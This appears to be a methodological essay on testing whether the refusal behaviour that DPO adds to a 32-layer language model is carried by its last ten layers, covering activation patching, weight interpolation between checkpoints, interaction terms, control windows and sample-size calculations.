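Let $h_a$ be the residual stream that enters the last ten layers, where $a$ is 0 if the earlier layers have their weights from before DPO and 1 if they have their weights from after it. Let $F_b(h_a)$ be what the last ten layers add to that stream, with $b$ defined in the same way for their own weights. The final states of the two checkpoints then differ by:

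$$\underbrace{h_1 - h_0}_{\text{written earlier}} + \underbrace{F_1(h_1) - F_1(h_0)}_{\text{response to earlier changes}} + \underbrace{F_1(h_0) - F_0(h_0)}_{\text{own weight changes}}$$

The claim could mean that DPO's effect passes through what the last ten layers compute, or that DPO put refusal into those layers. Changes to the layers' own weights count in favour of either reading, but their response to changes in earlier layers counts only in favour of the first.

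### The three tests proposed in *SPINAL*

Das and colleagues propose three causal tests, and each needs something added before it can settle the claim.

One test would be to swap the activations of the last ten layers between the base and DPO checkpoints on the same prompts, and check whether the behaviour and the SPINAL measurements transfer together. In the most specific version, the base model receives the DPO model's hidden states in all ten layers. This would transfer the behaviour almost regardless of what those layers do, as would any whole-state patch that includes the last layer. It would also transfer the SPINAL measurements, because they are computed from the inserted states. A better test would insert only what the ten layers add. If $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the states entering those layers in the base and DPO models, and $F_0$ and $F_1$ give what each model's layers add, the patched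 final state would be $h_0 + F_1(h_1)$. The test would also include the reverse patch, $h_1 + F_0(h_0)$. To get whole answers, researchers could run both checkpoints side by side on the same growing text and patch at every token.

The second proposal, "layer surgery", would weaken or strengthen the last layers by resetting them, removing add-on matrices from training, or mixing the weights of the two checkpoints. Mixing is more useful than resetting, which would probably break the model:

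$$\theta_l(\lambda) = \theta_l^0 + \lambda\,(\theta_l^1 - \theta_l^0) \quad \text{for the last ten layers}$$

Lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0 in the trained model gradually undoes DPO in those layers alone, which tests whether DPO's changes to them are necessary. The proposal leaves out the test of whether those changes are sufficient, which would raise $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 in the same layers of the earlier checkpoint.

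Das and colleagues would also repeat the training, updating either only the last layers or only the others. But ten layers of a 32-layer model have fewer than half as many weights as the other 22, so training other blocks of ten layers would be a fairer comparison. Even then, ordinary DPO may have used other layers.

Combining weights from the $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$ checkpoints gives four models. Let $R_{ab}$ be the refusal rate with earlier layers from checkpoint $a$ and the last ten from checkpoint $b$. Then $R_{01} - R_{00}$ measures how much refusal the changed last layers produce by themselves, and $R_{11} - R_{10}$ measures how much refusal is lost when those changes are removed. Existing transplant experiments with safety-trained weights have mostly measured only the first difference.

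### The checkpoints and the measurements

The two checkpoints should differ only in preference training. Public pairs often differ in other ways, so it is safest to save a model after supervised fine-tuning, train it with DPO and save it again. Researchers should then check that DPO added enough refusal to study. In OLMo-2 1B, for example, most refusal was in place before DPO began. A third checkpoint, trained with DPO for just as long on preferences unrelated to safety, would show which changes come from fine-tuning in general.

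People or a grading model should judge refusal from full answers, without being told which version produced them. To check whether the effect is specific to refusal, researchers should also test the same versions on harmless requests that sound dangerous and on general ability.

Scoring full answers gives only a yes or no for each prompt, which can hide partial effects. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures while researchers are still looking for relevant components, and accept yes-or-no measures for confirming a hypothesis. They most trust the difference between two logits, which for refusal is the refusal margin. But this difference can also rise because a patch damages the model. If the model strongly favours compliance, damage that evens out its predictions will lower the compliance logit and look like a return of refusal. Reporting both logits separately would reveal this.

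Measuring probabilities can also hide components that suppress the correct answer, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) shows with the sentence about Mary and John. GPT-2 Small has two attention heads that suppress the correct name. In runs on altered sentences, that name had an average probability of only 0.03, so patching could lower the average by at most 0.03. A search based on probability missed one of the heads, while one based on logit difference found both. A probability-based search could likewise miss a late component that suppresses refusal if the model already gives refusal words almost no probability.

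The choice of replacement activations also affects the result. Zhang and Nanda compared random noise with natural substitutes, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", in experiments on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the apparent peak in the middle MLP layers was two to five times as high. They recommend natural substitutes where possible, because noise can push a model into states that did not occur in training. For a claim about DPO, the obvious replacement is the other checkpoint's activations on the same prompt, since the topic, wording and length stay the same. Combining two checkpoints can still produce unusual states, which is another reason to test general ability.

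### Other windows of ten layers

If every layer contributed equally, the last ten layers of a 32-layer model would account for about 31% of the added refusal, so a claim about those layers needs a comparison with other runs of ten consecutive layers.

Das and colleagues suggest sliding the window through the network and checking whether their geometric signal is still strongest at the end. Researchers should run the same sweep for the interventions. Das and colleagues also suggest defining the window by relative depth, such as the last 10% of layers, but that is about three layers in a 32-layer model. Researchers need to fix the definition before they see the results.

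DPO may have changed some windows more than others, and a larger change may have a larger effect wherever it is. The size of the change in a window $S$ is:

$$D_S = \sqrt{\sum_{l \in S} \lVert \theta_l^1 - \theta_l^0 \rVert^2}$$

If the change in the last ten layers is twice as large as the change in a middle window, setting $\lambda = 0.5$ in the last ten makes the two changes equal in size. This matched comparison shows whether a change of a given size matters more near the output. The unmatched comparison is also worth reporting because it shows where the changes DPO made have the most effect.

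Comparisons between unequal interventions can mislead. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) compared patching one component at a time with patching two together, to see which design better separates rival explanations. In 105 of 185 runs, joint patching seemed worse at testing at least one possible difference between explanations, but the single patches had covered a wider range of values. When both designs used the same range, this happened in only 9 runs.

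Depth biases the comparison between the last ten layers and control windows. When researchers undo DPO's changes in a middle window, later layers can compensate, which is called self-repair. No layers come after the last ten, so that window may look more important than it is. Repeating the layer-output patches with later layers frozen would show how much of the difference comes from self-repair. A further control that keeps depth the same would be a random weight change of equal size within the last ten layers. Li and colleagues similarly drew their control neurons from the same layers as their candidates.

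### Testing layers together

Zhang and Nanda also found that patching a window of layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of the effects of patching each layer alone. In one set of experiments on factual recall, patching windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed single-layer effects. They advise patching single layers first and treating a window's result as a joint effect. A result for the last ten layers would therefore not show that each of them matters, or that layer 30 matters more than layer 20.

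Kadu and colleagues show why it is risky to add up effects measured by patching one component at a time. They examine which explanations this method can tell apart in an idealised case where each component's output depends linearly on the outputs of earlier ones. If the candidate explanations are cubic polynomials, a standard class, the method leaves 30% of the class's dimensions untested with two components and 71% with five.

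They propose measuring directly whether the effect of one component stays the same when another changes. Applied to the four hybrids, their measure is:

$$T = R_{11} - R_{10} - R_{01} + R_{00}$$

If $T$ is zero, DPO's changes to the last ten layers add the same amount of refusal whether or not the earlier layers have changed. A positive value means that they add more refusal when the earlier layers have also changed, and a negative value means that they add less because the two sets of changes partly substitute for each other. Because refusal rates have thresholds and limits, researchers should also calculate $T$ for the refusal margin.

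Interactions can be small. For two kinds of attention head in GPT-2 Small, Kadu and colleagues found that changing the earlier head typically altered the later head's effect by only 2.62%, with the later head's output held fixed. For refusal, though, transplants have already shown that some blocks have little effect alone but a much larger effect together.

To find backup layers, researchers should also undo DPO in the last ten layers and one other window of layers at the same time, and calculate the interaction between the two removals.

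### How many prompts?

Suppose DPO raised refusal of harmful prompts from 40% to 60%, and researchers want to know whether a hybrid refuses like the earlier checkpoint or the later one. With different prompts for each model, the number needed per model is:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two refusal rates and $\bar p$ is their average. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For refusal rates of 60% and 40%, the formula gives 97 prompts per model.

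Using the same prompts for both models can reduce this number. What matters then is the share of prompts that one model refuses and the other answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* would be the natural reference for average scores, but for yes-or-no outcomes a formula in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, which concerns medical tests, is more convenient. It gives these numbers for the same example:

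| Prompts refused only by the 60% model | Prompts refused only by the 40% model | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 28 |
| 25% | 5% | 52 |
| 30% | 10% | 74 |
| 36% | 16% | 98 |

In the last row, the two models' refusals are unrelated, so pairing does not lower the number per model. Two versions of one model will usually agree more than that. The number of pairs needed also depends on the test. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the exact conditional test needs considerably more pairs than the mid-*p* version to reach the same power.

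Smaller differences take many more prompts to detect. Telling 60% from 50% takes 388 unpaired prompts per model, and two windows may well differ by only that much. Testing many windows also raises the number of prompts needed. A 32-layer model has 23 possible windows of ten neighbouring layers. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) suggests dividing the permitted error rate by the number of candidates, which would raise the 52 prompts in the second row to 105.

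These numbers assume independent prompts. Twenty requests in five wordings each are not 100 independent prompts, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions when it estimates uncertainty. It also cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

Researchers should choose the layers without using the prompts from the final test. Kadu and colleagues also advise fixing the criteria in advance and reporting a comparison as unresolved if the data are inconclusive. They did so when most effects in their control heads were too small to distinguish from numerical noise.

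Since the claim is about one model, the transplants need only one pair of checkpoints. Restricted training needs several random seeds, because two runs on the same layers can produce different results. A general claim about DPO needs several seeds and model families. Each training run then counts as one observation, no matter how many prompts the resulting model is tested on.

### What the results could mean

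The table continues the example in which DPO raised refusal from 40% to 60%. The first two columns show the hybrids' refusal rates, $R_{01}$ and $R_{10}$.

| Only the last ten layers from after DPO | All except the last ten from after DPO | Other result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | Other windows matter much less | DPO's changes to the last ten layers are sufficient and necessary for the added refusal in this model |
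| 60% | 60% | | Sufficient but not necessary: changes elsewhere also produce the refusal |
| 40% | 40% | | Necessary but not sufficient: the last ten layers need changes in earlier ones |
| 40% | 60% | The geometry changes most in the last ten layers, but patching their outputs has no effect | The cause is earlier, and the late geometry is a by-product |
| 40% | 60% | Patching in the last ten layers' outputs from the DPO model gives 60% | The last ten layers can turn earlier changes into refusal without changes of their own |
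| 40% | 60% | Training only the last ten layers gives 60% | They can learn refusal, but ordinary DPO put it elsewhere |
| 46% | 54% | Every window of ten has the same effect | The added refusal is spread evenly over the network |
| 60% | 40% | Refusal of harmless requests changes just as much | The last ten layers control general caution, or the intervention is not specific |

Real results will rarely be this clear. If the hybrids refused 52% and 47% of prompts, for example, the last ten layers would account for 12 or 13 of the 20 added percentage points. That would support a claim about their share of the effect, but "the last ten layers mediate refusal" would be too strong.

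### Is this standard too costly?

A developer who checks dozens of merged or compressed models cannot run all these experiments on each one. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that interventional evidence takes many experiments and often requires people to label the outputs. Geometric measures take far less work.

Some interventions take much more compute than others. Testing three windows in both directions, along with the two original checkpoints, means evaluating eight models. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, they would generate 1,600 answers, which is manageable for a small model. Restricted training takes far more compute, because training only each of the three windows, and then everything except each window, requires 18 runs with three seeds per setup.

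Researchers can also use fewer samples by stopping early. Ordinary confidence intervals become unreliable if researchers check the results repeatedly and stop when they look good. Asiaee's method uses intervals that stay valid under repeated checking and narrow faster when scores vary little. For a circuit of 13 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, it needed 102 samples to confirm that patching restored at least 90% of the behaviour, while a more conservative method needed 1,875. The reduction would probably be smaller for refusal, because the restored share in that experiment was consistently close to 1, whereas yes-or-no outcomes vary most when the refusal rate is near 50%.

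Joshi and colleagues argue that a method's success on one task carries over to others only if the evidence rules out explanations that would fail on those other tasks. They are replying to researchers who would drop the causal standard and judge a method by whether it works on a well-chosen practical task. Ruling out such explanations matters most when a developer wants to rely on a method for new attacks or new models.

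The objection is right about routine auditing, because an audit can make a weaker claim. Geometric measurements alone can show that the last ten layers changed after DPO. To call such a change a useful warning sign, researchers need to show that it predicts worse behaviour in models they did not use to develop the measure. One well-controlled intervention can show that altering those layers can alter refusal.

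A developer who plans to freeze the last ten layers during later training to preserve refusal is relying on the stronger claim that changes to earlier layers cannot remove it.
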